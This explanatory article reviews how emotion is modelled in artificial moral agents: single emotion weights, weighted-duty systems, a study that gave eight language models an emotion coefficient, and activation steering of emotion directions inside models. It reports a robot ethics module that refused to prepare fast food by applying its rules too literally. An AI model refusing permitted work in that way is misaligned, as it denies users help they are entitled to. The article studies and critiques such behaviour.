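# Modelling emotion in artificial moral agents: numerical weights, appraisal and value-sensitive architectures

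## Emotion in machines that make moral choices

An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to take moral considerations into account when it decides what to do. A typical example is a care robot that has to choose between respecting a patient's refusal of medicine and alerting a doctor. Many designers have the machine make such choices by following rules or calculating consequences. Some also give emotion a role, largely because it seems to play one in human choices.

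Researchers have modelled emotion in artificial moral agents in three main ways. The simplest is an emotion weight, a single number, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how much emotion counts relative to other considerations in a decision. Appraisal models derive particular emotions, such as fear or guilt, from an evaluation of what an event means for the agent's goals, standards and attitudes. A value-sensitive architecture stores moral values explicitly, detects when an event or planned action threatens one of them, and uses this to predict which emotions the agent would feel. Those predicted emotions then help the agent choose between plans.

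*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes artificial moral agents in a substantial sense, which would have rights and responsibilities, from a looser usage that borrows the word "agent" from software engineering and raises neither question. It also describes four types of machine that the philosopher James Moor distinguished in 2006. An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter morally. An implicit ethical agent, such as a safe autopilot, behaves well because of how it was built. An explicit ethical agent works out what to do from moral considerations, for instance by estimating utility with formal methods, and a full ethical agent can also justify its judgements. Designers who use emotion mostly aim to build explicit ethical agents, and their designs don't require the machine to bear responsibility.

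Computing deals with emotion in three ways. A care robot might recognise from a patient's voice or face that the patient is afraid. It might display concern, with a softer tone or a lowered head. Or it might have an internal state that works somewhat as concern does in a nurse, so that checking on the patient takes priority over tidying the room. Each of these can exist without the others. A recognised emotion may well inform a moral decision, but it is information about the patient rather than a state of the robot. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) reserve that term for internal states, defined as emotion states integrated into a system's representations and decision-making. They rated the generation of emotional output from explicit labels as mature, but found that most methods for letting emotion-like states steer decisions had not advanced beyond early prototypes.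 Emotion weights, appraisal models and value-sensitive architectures all belong to this less developed area.

### The parts of an emotion

Researchers don't agree on a definition of emotion. Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues, in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, cite a count of at least 150 psychological and philosophical theories. They argue that research can proceed with a working definition, which needs only standard examples (joy, fear, pity, pride) and a few features that hardly anyone disputes.

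The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) illustrates those features with a hiker who suddenly meets a grizzly bear. The hiker's fear is about the bear, which is its object, and involves an evaluation of the bear as dangerous. The fear has a negative valence, whereas joy or pride would have a positive one, and it has an intensity, or strength. It comes with a tendency to act, in this case to flee, and with a feeling, the unpleasant experience of being afraid. A racing heart, a change of expression and a narrowing of attention usually accompany the fear.

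An emotion can be mistaken because it evaluates its object. Fear presents its object as dangerous, and anger presents its object as a slight. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object has the property the emotion attributes to it, so fear of a grizzly is fitting and fear of a harmless moth is not. We can't tell whether fear is fitting from a report that someone is afraid "to degree 0.7", because the report doesn't specify what the person fears.

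A robot's emotional state can also be intense while its valence is neutral. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot's emotional state with four non-negative numbers, for hope, fear, frustration and relief. The robot's valence is the sum of hope and relief minus the sum of fear and frustration. A separate weighted sum gives its arousal, or how stirred up it is. A robot with hope and fear both at 0.6 and the other two numbers at zero has a valence of zero, the same as a robot with all four at zero, but its arousal may be high.

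Theorists disagree about which part of an emotion is essential. Some follow William James and identify an emotion with the feeling of changes in one's own body. Others consider the evaluation or the motivation to act essential. The dispute matters for machines because, on a strict feeling theory, a program without experience has no emotions.

Builders of computational models mostly avoid the question of whether machines feel anything by defining emotion functionally. Reisenzein and colleagues count an artificial agent as having emotions if it has internal states whose causes and effects resemble those of human emotions, without claiming that existing machines experience anything. Nicole Rust, in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, compares this with the word "memory", which people use for a laptop's capacity to store and retrieve information without supposing that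 the laptop experiences remembering as a person does.

Work on very different systems shows the same restraint. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that arise from the model's internal representations of emotion concepts. They add that this does not imply any subjective experience. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) treats emotion-like control as a family of shortcuts for choosing actions with limited resources, which an agent can use without ascribing feelings to itself. *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (2018) sets conscious experience aside so that researchers can study emotion in animals.

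A functional model of emotion is a hypothesis about causes and effects, and researchers can test it by changing the agent's internal state and observing whether its conduct changes. Even if it does, it would remain unclear whether the agent feels anything, or whether an unfelt emotion can play the same moral role as a felt one.

### Reasons for and against giving machines emotion

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces distrust of emotion from Plato and Aristotle, who saw emotion as a source of irrationality, through the Stoics to Kant, with David Hume as the notable exception. Hume held that reason alone cannot move anyone to act and can only find ways to satisfy the passions. Designers who give machines emotion-like states are closer to Hume, and they offer three main reasons for doing so.

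One function of emotion is to direct attention. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued that emotion interrupts what an agent is doing when something more urgent comes up. *Computationally Modeling Human Emotion* illustrates this with an actor whose rehearsal was disturbed by a dove flying in through the window. Within about 2.6 seconds, the actor retreated, raised an umbrella as a weapon, and then tried to help the bird, which had become caught in a colleague's hair. A machine that meets moral problems in the middle of other work needs a similar way to notice them, although a well-chosen alarm rule might work equally well in a narrow setting.

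Emotion could also motivate a robot to act. Balkenius and colleagues imagine a robot that watches one agent hit another and hears the victim cry out. They want the robot to respond with something like anger or compassion, which should move it to reproach the attacker and perhaps step in. They argue that fixed laws of robotics, like those in Isaac Asimov's fiction, work only for a robot that fully understands the rules, foresees every consequence and never misperceives the scene. They propose to ground a robot's values in its own bodily needs and in what it learns from dealing with others. It is unclear whether this is safer, since the robot's values would then depend on its history.

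Designers also hope that emotion will make a machine's conduct intelligible, since people infer one another's beliefs, desires and intentions from emotional displays and adjust their behaviour accordingly. But a robot's look of regret can be scripted, in which case it is easy to read and may be misleading. Li and colleagues observe that transparency and trust improve only when users can see the emotional variables that actually affect decisions, for instance in a log written at the moment of choice.

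Critics reply that emotional mechanisms are unnecessary or harmful, and Li and colleagues collect several of their arguments. AlphaGo played the board game Go without any emotional mechanism. In one experiment, people found a robot assistant that apologised and showed emotion more personable, but it took much longer over an assembly task. Emotional machines may also give people the illusion of a relationship or covertly influence their values. An agent with negative emotions might prioritise relieving them over doing its task.

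These objections concern different things. AlphaGo's success is weak evidence about moral choices, because Go has an undisputed winner and moral choices have no agreed score. The objections about the slow assembly robot and the illusion of relationship concern the display of emotion, which a designer can leave out. The worry about self-regulation concerns internal states, since a robot that acts to reduce its own guilt could succeed by avoiding evidence of harm instead of avoiding harm. Li and colleagues, who favour artificial emotion for highly autonomous systems but not for narrow tools, would limit the strength and type of emotional states and let an outside control suspend them. By their rating, nobody had built such a safety governor as of 2025.

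Some supporters think machines will have emotions whatever designers intend. Li and colleagues cite Yann LeCun's view that an autonomous agent's built-in costs, together with its predictions of future costs, already amount to emotions. If so, such agents have emotions by definition, and an emotional machine need not differ from any other machine that scores outcomes. The more contestable claim is that guilt or fear, each with its own object, evaluation and tendency to act, adds something to a moral decision that a general score does not.

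### The human evidence

Much of the case for emotional machines relies on studies of people. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes needed for normal emotional responses. These patients keep their general intelligence and knowledge of social rules, but they feel less compassion, shame and guilt, and they often make bad decisions. Damasio proposes that they lack "somatic markers", the gut reactions that mark options as good or bad while a person deliberates.

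*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young, Damasio and colleagues, 2007) compared how six patients with prefrontal damage, twelve people with brain damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people judged 50 imaginary scenarios. The groups did not differ significantly on non-moral scenarios, or on moral ones in which the harm is impersonal, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. On scenarios involving "personal" harm, they differed only in the high-conflict cases. In the eight low-conflict cases, such as abandoning one's baby to escape the burden of caring for it, every patient rejected the act, as did almost everyone else. In the 13 high-conflict cases, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other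 brain-damaged group.

Koenigs and colleagues conclude that emotion is necessary for normal judgement in a limited set of dilemmas. The patients apparently handled most cases with explicit norms alone, which suggests that a machine could too. But where their judgements differed from other people's, they favoured saving the larger number of lives, and whether that is a defect is a moral question that can't be settled with brain scans. The study also had only six patients, and their brain damage does more than remove emotion. In a bargaining game, patients with similar injuries rejected unfair offers unusually often, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger.

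The psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes the broader claim, known as intuitionism, that quick, automatic intuitions produce most moral judgements and that reasoning comes afterwards to defend them. His best-known evidence is "moral dumbfounding", in which people condemn acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or eating a dog that is already dead, but struggle to say why. May and Kumar (2018), in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, reply that someone who cannot state a reason may still have reasoned unconsciously, and that later studies suggest people do see harm in such acts.

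May and Kumar also point out that an emotion accompanying a moral judgement may cause it, result from it or merely occur at the same time. To find out which, experimenters have induced disgust with foul smells, messy desks and hypnosis. Early studies reported harsher moral judgements, but a later meta-analysis found the effect slight and inconsistent. May and Kumar see better evidence that emotions aroused by the judged act itself, such as disgust at cheating, play a role, though it is still uncertain whether the emotion causes the judgement or the reverse. Reasoning can also influence emotion. For example, people who give up meat on moral grounds tend to become disgusted by it. May and Kumar conclude that both reasoning and emotion take part in moral judgement and that nobody yet knows how central emotion is.

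Joshua May also argues that reasoning suffices. In *Moral Rationalism on the Brain* (2023), he draws on neuroscience to claim that moral judgement depends essentially on general capacities for inference, which people use to work out an action's consequences, the agent's intent and the norms that apply. If he is right, a machine could make all three inferences without anything resembling emotion. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes an artificial moral agent that works in roughly this way, inferring its obligations from explicit reasons and ranking them when two conflict. Even if people need emotion to judge well, a machine might reach the same judgements by another route. The human evidence gives designers a reason to experiment with emotion, especially where norms conflict, but does not show that they must use it.

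### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

All these systems represent emotions as numbers, and the type of scale determines which comparisons between those numbers are meaningful. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. Places in a race are ordinal because the runners in second and third may have finished a hundredth of a second apart or a full minute. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero point is a convention. In Fahrenheit, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68. A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios are also meaningful. Four kilograms of flour is twice as much as two kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

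A machine's decision can depend on whether the numbers it uses for emotion measure intensity or only rank it. Suppose a program records mild, moderate and strong guilt as 1, 2 and 3, and adds up the guilt that each of two plans would bring. A plan with two moderate pangs scores 4 and looks worse than a plan with one strong pang, which scores 3. But if the numbers only rank guilt, 1, 2 and 10 would serve equally well, and the plan with the strong pang would look worse, by 10 to 4. A designer who adds emotions together, or multiplies their intensity by a weight, therefore assumes that the numbers do more than rank intensity.

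## Weighing emotion with one adjustable number

The simplest way to give emotion a role in a moral choice is to multiply it by a weight and add the result to the output of the machine's reasoning. A designer who already has a program that reasons about duties or consequences can leave it unchanged. An inspector can see the weight, and a log can record it beside every decision. A user who finds a robot too cold or too indulgent can change the weight without retraining.

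The single weight also makes experiments easier. A researcher can run the same dilemma at several settings, including 0, where the machine relies on reasoning alone, and trace any change in conduct to the weight. This is much harder in a design with a dozen interacting emotional variables. The weight is also useful because people disagree about how much emotion should influence a moral choice. A hospital and a family could buy the same model of robot and choose different settings.

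### The weighted sum and its flip point

In the general form of this design, every option has a reasoned score and an emotional score, both between 0 and 1. With *w* as the emotion weight, the machine picks the option with the highest total:

score = (1 − *w*) × reasoned score + *w* × emotional score

Suppose a patient refuses medicine and begs a care robot not to tell the doctor. On reasoning alone, telling the doctor scores 0.7 and keeping quiet scores 0.3. On emotion alone, here sympathy with the patient's distress, the scores are 0.2 and 0.8. If emotion has weight *w* and reasoning has weight 1 − *w*, telling the doctor scores 0.7 − 0.5*w* overall and keeping quiet scores 0.3 + 0.5*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.4, so the robot tells the doctor below that value and keeps quiet above it. Raising *w* from 0 to 0.39 therefore doesn't change what the robot does, but raising it from 0.39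 to 0.41 reverses the decision.

When reason and emotion disagree about two options, the flip point is the gap between the reasoned scores divided by the sum of that gap and the gap between the emotional scores. Here it is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6), or 0.4. If sympathy favoured silence only mildly, by 0.6 to 0.4, the flip point would rise to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67. A robot set at 0.5 would then keep quiet in the first case and call the doctor in the second. This is sensible enough, because strong feelings ought to prevail more easily than weak ones, but it means that a weight of 0.5 does not make a robot "half emotional" in a way that carries over from one dilemma to the next. The arithmetic also assumes that emotional intensities can be meaningfully multiplied, which theorists dispute.

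Suppose the robot has a third option, which is to spend an hour trying to persuade the patient first, and that this compromise scores 0.55 on reason and 0.6 on emotion. It wins at every weight between about 0.27 and 0.56, and the other two options win on either side of that range. If the compromise scored 0.45 on both counts, however, it would never win, because its total would be 0.45 at every weight and one of the other two options always scores at least 0.5. Many nurses would still prefer it because it is the only option that scores above 0.3 on both reason and emotion, but no weight can express that preference.

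### Eight language models and a hungry dog

Lykov, Altamirano Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Robots Can Feel*, built an ethics module for robots around a setting called the Emotion Weight Coefficient. The module is part of CognitiveOS, an operating system for robots that run on large language models. The system's existing ethics module checked tasks against Asimov's three laws and seven further rules, and it sometimes applied them so literally that the robot refused to prepare fast food on health grounds.

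The new module is essentially a long prompt. The language model receives a description of the situation and an annotated example of the answer format. It first names the main issue and explains what makes the case difficult. Then it writes a "logical" section and an "emotional" section. In each, it proposes a solution, lists the pros and cons, and proposes an improved solution that takes both approaches into account. Finally, the model looks for a compromise between the two improved solutions. Lykov and colleagues thought a true compromise was impossible where the two solutions contradict each other, so they added the coefficient, from 0 to 1, to set how much emotion counts in the final decision.

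The paper describes no multiplication, and the two sections contain proposals in words, with no scores that a program could weight and add. The researchers tested the models through public web pages and a site for comparing chatbots, so any arithmetic would have had to take place in the model's own text. In practice, the coefficient was part of the prompt, and the model wrote a decision to go with it. A user can still adjust the coefficient but can't calculate in advance the value at which the decision would change. An inspector who sees "0.5" can't tell from it how the model reached its decision, only what the model was told.

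Lykov and colleagues tried the coefficient at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3, Mistral Large, China's Qwen1.5 and Russia's GigaChat Pro. They report two scenarios. In the first, the owner has told the robot to prepare a hamburger patty for dinner, but the neighbour can't get home and the neighbour's dog has gone hungry for several days. The patty is the only food in the refrigerator and the robot can't consult the owner, so it must either disobey or leave the dog hungry. In the second, a doctor has prescribed a diet for the owner, but the owner is hungry and keeps demanding unhealthy food from the refrigerator. There is nothing healthier in the house.

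| Emotion weight | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that feed the dog (of 8) | 3 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Models that break the diet (of 8) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 7 |

With the coefficient at 0, every model's final decision matched its own logical answer in both scenarios, and at 0.75 every decision matched the model's emotional answer. The coefficient shifted decisions in much the same direction across models from several countries and companies, with no extra training, which supports the claim that the method does not depend on one particular model.

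### A dial that works like a switch

The table records only which of two actions the robot would take, so it can't show a gradual response even if there was one. Lykov and colleagues mention that some models at middle settings tried to change the owner's mind, or served a small portion of the unhealthy food beside something healthier. These answers would be the most interesting result of a middle weight, but the table counts each one only as keeping or breaking the diet.

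The rise from 0 to 2 to 4 to 8 in the diet scenario is a count of models, none of which became gradually more willing. Qwen and GigaChat switched between 0 and 0.25, GPT-4 and Mistral between 0.25 and 0.5, and the other four between 0.5 and 0.75. The weighted sum would produce roughly this pattern if each model had its own flip point. A household with one robot running one model would find that most movements of the dial did nothing and one reversed the robot's conduct.

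Some answers do not fit a weighted sum. When *w* is 1, the reasoned score drops out of the formula, so the emotional answer must win. Yet at a coefficient of 1, GPT-3.5 gave an emotional answer in favour of serving the food and then decided to refuse it, although at 0.75 it had served the food. In a weighted sum, changing the coefficient changes only how the two sets of scores combine, but here the separate answers changed too. In the dog scenario, Gemini's logical answer was to feed the dog at 0 and to keep the patty for the owner at every higher setting. A model that writes its whole answer with the coefficient in its context does not keep the scores separate from the weighting, although chance variation between runs could also explain these shifts.

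Chance may also have affected the paper's most interesting observation. Lykov and colleagues describe a robot that feeds the dog when the coefficient is 0, because it reasons that it should protect living beings and that the owner would do the same. At high settings it feeds the dog out of compassion. At 0.25, though, it gives the patty to the owner. They explain that at this setting the robot simulates fear of the owner's displeasure instead of compassion for the dog, and conclude that the type of emotion matters as well as its strength. If a low setting does replace compassion with fear, the coefficient isn't working as a weight should, because multiplying compassion by a small number should give weak compassion.

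The published answers give this explanation little support. Only Gemini and GPT-3.5 fed the dog at 0, kept the patty for the owner at 0.25 and fed the dog again at 0.5. At 0.25, the emotional answer from both models was still to feed the dog, but the logical answer had changed. A model's text may well have mentioned fear, but the recorded answers suggest that these two models followed their logical section. The general point that fear and compassion of equal strength can lead to opposite acts is sound without this example.

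One of the paper's percentages is also wrong. Lykov and colleagues report that 87.5% of the models followed their emotional answer in the dog scenario with the coefficient at 0.5. Seven of the eight did feed the dog, but GigaChat did so on logical grounds and against its own emotional answer, so the correct figure is six of eight, or 75%. They contrast the 87.5% with 50% in the diet scenario and infer that users could calibrate the coefficient to each situation. The corrected difference is small, at six models against four, or against five if one counts Gemini, whose logical and emotional answers on the diet agreed at that setting.

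The statistical test also contains a harmless error. The paper reports a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which is a reasonable choice when the same eight models answer at every setting. But its degrees of freedom, 4 and 35, belong to a test on independent groups, which would treat the answers as coming from 40 different models. Scoring the published answers as 0 or 1 and running the independent-groups test gives exactly the values in the paper, *F* = 8.54 for the dog and 11.2 for the diet. The repeated-measures test has 4 and 28 degrees of freedom and gives about 9.5 and 14.0, so the coefficient still has an effect, and it looks a little stronger.

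The study's small sample is a greater limitation. The tables give only one answer per model per setting, so they don't show how often a model's answers would vary if the question were repeated. Lykov and colleagues also chose scenarios that illustrate the process clearly, and left out some dilemmas because the models declined to discuss sensitive content. They therefore recommend uncensored models, which is an odd choice for a module meant to make robots behave ethically.

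### Evidence from newer models

All eight models are several generations out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones. Three later studies of related questions together give some idea of how a newer model might respond to an emotion setting.

The first concerns whether language models respond to intensity in fine steps. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku, a language model, to allocate a resource, changing only an adverb of degree or the starting state of the system across 6,620 runs. The ten adverbs, which ranged from "slightly" to "drastically", produced only five distinct median allocations. Four of the weaker words led to the same median, while stronger ones jumped to higher levels. The order was broadly right, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between word strength and allocation size, but the steps were uneven and shifted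 with the starting state. Making the model's output more random spread the answers out but did not restore the lost distinctions. A model may handle "0.25" better than "slightly", but a user of the Emotion Weight Coefficient would have met the same pattern of plateaus and jumps.

A weight of 0 may also fail to remove emotion from a language model's judgement. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a few words about the narrator's feelings ("Feeling joy, ...") to everyday moral situations, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, without changing the act itself. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, rated the moral acceptability of each version from 1 to 7. Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The ratings from Qwen-3-8B, a small model, shifted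 most, by 1.21 points up and 1.15 down, while those from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted much less. In a second set of cases, which paired reasonable claims with unreasonable ones, the added emotion reversed the order of the two in up to 20% of cases. Human raters did not shift systematically in this way.

None of these models had an emotion weight or instructions to consider feelings, but an emotional word in the description of a situation was enough to change their judgments. If a robot's "logical" section comes from the same kind of model, emotion can affect it at any setting of the weight, although the results suggest that this is a smaller problem in more capable models. Saim and Jiang also found that remorse raised acceptability and relief lowered it, even though remorse is a negative emotion and relief a positive one. This may be because a narrator's remorse suggests that they take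 the moral question seriously, while relief suggests that they don't. A designer who counted every negative emotion against an act would wrongly predict that remorse lowers acceptability.

*Outraged AI* (2025) compares how people and language models decide whether to punish unfairness at a cost to themselves. Models trained to reason at length reported stronger feelings about unfair treatment than people did, and gave emotion priority over both fairness and cost. People gave more weight to fairness and cost. More importantly, as punishing became more expensive, emotion had less influence on people's decisions but more influence on the reasoning models' decisions. In the weighted sum, the human *w* falls as the cost of punishing rises, so a robot with a fixed weight would match people at one cost but not at others.

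### Moral duties with weights

More than a decade earlier, Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn had built a system that calculates with numerical weights. They started with moral reasoning alone. *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) describes a program that advises on medical cases by weighing three duties: respect for the patient's autonomy (weight 1), non-maleficence, or not doing harm (0.74), and beneficence, or doing good (0.52). For each possible action, the program stores a number between −1 and 1, called a belief, for how far the action serves each duty. It multiplies each belief by the duty's weight and adds the results to get the action's "morality".

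One case is a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of an irrational fear of medicines and will probably die without it. Trying again to persuade the patient scores −0.5 for autonomy and 1 for each of the other duties. After weighting, the total is −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76. Accepting the refusal has the opposite values and totals −0.76. The program therefore recommends trying again, as the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock do in their analysis of the case.

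If the patient refuses because of a long-standing religious belief, Buchanan and Brock hold that the decision is fully autonomous, so the carer must accept it. Accepting now scores 1 for autonomy, but its total is still −0.26, against 0.76 for trying again, so the weighted sum favours the wrong action. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy. With this rule, the program agreed with the ethicists on all six test cases.

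Pontier and Hoorn acknowledge an earlier warning, from Anderson, Anderson and Armen, that linear weights can't capture how duties relate, and their own cases prove it. The ethicists want the carer to accept the religious refusal but challenge a cancer patient who turns down chemotherapy in the false belief that there is no cancer. With the beliefs that Pontier and Hoorn assign, a weighted sum gets the religious case right only if non-maleficence and beneficence together weigh less than three quarters as much as autonomy, and the cancer case right only if they together weigh more than autonomy, so no set of weights gets both right. A weighted sum has no threshold like the one the ethicists are applying, on which a fully autonomous refusal is final and a less than fully autonomous one is open to challenge.

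Many people think some acts should never be done, however strong the feeling in their favour, so an emotion weight may need exceptions. A designer can add a rule for such acts, as Pontier and Hoorn did, but this makes the machine somewhat less simple because it then has a list of exceptions as well as a weight.

Later work on the same system used multiplication for a similar purpose. *Moral Coppélia*, by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, calculates autonomy by multiplying freedom from interference by the ability to make a considered choice. That ability is itself the product of information, cognitive functioning and reflection. A patient with 0.9 for information, 0.9 for cognitive functioning and 0 for reflection therefore scores 0 for the ability to make a considered choice, whereas averaging would give 0.6. With this change, the system's decisions matched the verdicts of Dutch health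 judges, who sometimes permitted short-term coercion so that a patient could regain the capacity to choose.

### Affect and the trolley cases

The moral reasoner had no emotions, so it could not reproduce a well-known pattern in human judgement. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Most people would divert it. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people would not do it. Both acts trade one life for five, so a program that evaluates acts only by how far they serve its duties gives the same answer in both dilemmas.

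Pontier and colleagues joined the reasoner to Silicon Coppélia, a model of emotion and affective decision-making. The combined system rates an action by its expected satisfaction:

expected satisfaction = *w*(mor) × morality + *w*(eu) × expected utility + *w*(emo) × expected emotional state

The first term comes from the duties. Expected utility measures how well the action serves the agent's own goals. The last term ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the action is expected to bring the agent close to the emotions it wants to have.

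To calculate that last term, the system uses beliefs about which emotions an action will bring. In one example from the paper, the belief that shoplifting leads to excitement has a strength of 0.6. Because feelings persist, the system blends this value with the agent's present emotion. If present excitement is 0.2 and half of it carries over, the expected level is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The system then adds up the weighted gaps between the expected and desired levels of each emotion and subtracts the total from 1.

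An example with invented numbers shows how the same weighted sum can give different answers to the two dilemmas. The example leaves out the agent's own goals and gives morality a weight of 0.6 and emotion 0.4. In both dilemmas, saving the five scores 0.6 on morality and doing nothing scores 0.4. If pulling the switch and leaving it alone both score 0.5 on emotion, pulling it wins by 0.56 to 0.44. If pushing the stranger scores 0.1 on emotion and standing still scores 0.6, standing still wins by 0.48 to 0.40. But if emotion's weight falls to 0.2 and morality's rises to 0.8, pushing wins by 0.50 to 0.44. The agent then resembles the patients with prefrontal damage, who were readier than other people to approve of harming one person directly to save several.

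With affect included, the system reproduced the usual human answers to both dilemmas, which the reasoner alone could not do. But it matched only two majority verdicts, and its designers supplied the beliefs about how each act would feel. A weighted sum with an adjustable emotional term could have matched the opposite verdicts just as well. The simulation shows that a weighted sum of reason and affect can produce the usual pattern, but it provides little evidence that people compute one.

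The match also doesn't explain why pushing feels worse. The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues suggested that the thought of pushing someone to their death is more emotionally salient than the thought of hitting a switch, and they found more emotional processing in the brain during such "personal" dilemmas. Pontier and colleagues argue instead that the difference comes from distance, because the stranger on the bridge stands close by while the people on the track are far away. The two accounts differ over a case in which the stranger stands just as close but falls through a trapdoor when someone pulls a lever. On Pontier's account, people should be about as reluctant to pull that lever as to push. The formula can fit either result, because its output depends on the emotional score that someone enters.

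Pontier and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which 153 people estimated how likely they would be to make a criminal choice in each of four scenarios, and rated how risky it seemed and how bad it would feel. The researchers also measured each person's "honesty-humility", a personality trait that includes fairness and a lack of interest in status and wealth. They matched each participant with a software agent, set its weight for morality according to this trait, and divided the remaining weight between rational and emotional considerations. They tuned the settings on half of the sample, then predicted the choices of the other half. The full model predicted better than versions that used only moral, only rational or only emotional factors.

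The predictions were for people whose answers were not used in the tuning, so they are better evidence than the trolley simulation that an emotional term carries information of its own. The evidence is still limited to what people say they would do in imagined situations, and they reported their own feelings too. A machine that predicts crime well by including emotion has learned how people choose, but it would not necessarily choose well itself. In this model the emotional term measures only whether the agent will get the feelings it wants, so the thrill of shoplifting counts in favour of shoplifting and only the moral term counts against it.

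### Who sets the weight

The emotional term can favour bad acts as well as good ones, so it matters a good deal who controls its weight. Pontier and Hoorn would vary the weight with the robot's job. In a system that advises doctors, moral reasoning should always override emotion. A companion robot could give morality a bit less weight, and a game character less still, since audiences often like characters who misbehave. The designer should make these choices in consultation with ethicists and people who work in the field.

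Lykov and colleagues let the user set the coefficient. They consider the unpredictability of simulated emotion undesirable in industry and wherever the stakes are high. The uses they have in mind are robots that interact with children and domestic assistants that reflect their owner's character. But the diet scenario takes place in a home with such an assistant, and the owner who demands the unhealthy food also controls the setting. An owner who is refused could simply raise the coefficient and ask again, since half the models followed the doctor's orders at 0.5 and none did at 0.75.

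A manufacturer could limit the settings an owner can choose. But flip points differ between dilemmas, so a ceiling that keeps the robot to a diet may also stop it from feeding a starving dog. In the 2024 tests, a ceiling of 0.25 would have kept six of the eight models to the diet, but the same six would have left the dog hungry in all but one case.

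## Scaling an emotion inside a language model

The Emotion Weight Coefficient reaches a language model as words in a prompt. Researchers can also apply a coefficient to emotion more literally, inside the model. They find a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion, multiply it by a chosen number, and add the result to that activity while the model is running. The prompt stays the same and need not mention emotion.

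### Finding the direction of an emotion

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, the model's internal activity for each token is a long list of numbers. This list is a vector, *h*, with a length and a direction. Many concepts appear to have their own directions, so that *h* lies further along the direction for fear when the text has more to do with fear.

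Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time. They had it write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its synonyms, so a story had to convey desperation through what the character did, said and thought. The researchers then recorded the model's activity on each story from the fiftieth token onwards, and averaged it over the 1,200 stories about desperation. From this they subtracted the average for all the emotions, which removes what the stories have in common, such as having characters and a plot:

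*v* = average activity on stories about desperation − average activity on stories about all emotions

They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues. What remains is the direction for desperation. To steer the model, they add a multiple of it to the activity:

*h′* = *h* + *a* × *v*

Here *a* is the steering strength. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, which average (3, 1) on stories about desperation and (1, 2) on all the stories. The direction is the difference, (2, −1). If the current activity is (4, 4) and *a* is 0.5, the new activity is (5, 3.5), which the later layers use instead. A strength of 0 changes nothing, and a negative strength pushes the activity away from desperation.

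The directions respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" direction increased in the later layers, although the user's words were just as cheerful.

### What the steering strength measures

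The steering strength sets the length of the added vector, and researchers measure it in different units. Sofroniew and colleagues express it as a fraction of the typical length of the activity vector in the layer they are steering, so at 0.05 the added vector is 5% as long as the activity vector. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, used a strength of 8 on Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model. Their unit is the root mean square of the numbers in the activity vector. In this model, each token's activity vector contains 3,072 numbers and is about 55 times as long as that unit, so a strength of 8 is roughly 14% of the vector's length. They steered ten successive layers, but only at the last token of the input.

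For a fixed model, layer and direction, a strength of 0.1 adds exactly twice as much as 0.05. The intervention therefore has a ratio scale, but the formula doesn't imply that a model steered at 0.1 is twice as desperate as one steered at 0.05. A strength of zero doesn't mean zero desperation, because the prompt may already have moved the activity along that direction. The value of *a* also depends on the length of *v*, since a researcher could double the length of *v* and halve *a* without changing the intervention.

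Expressing each steering strength as a fraction of the activation vector's length would make strengths easier to compare, but equal strengths can still have very different effects across models and emotions. Wang and colleagues steered Llama towards six emotions, and another model judged that the tone of its replies matched the target emotion in 91% of cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering produced happiness and surprise about 93% of the time, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes Qwen harder to steer towards negative emotions.

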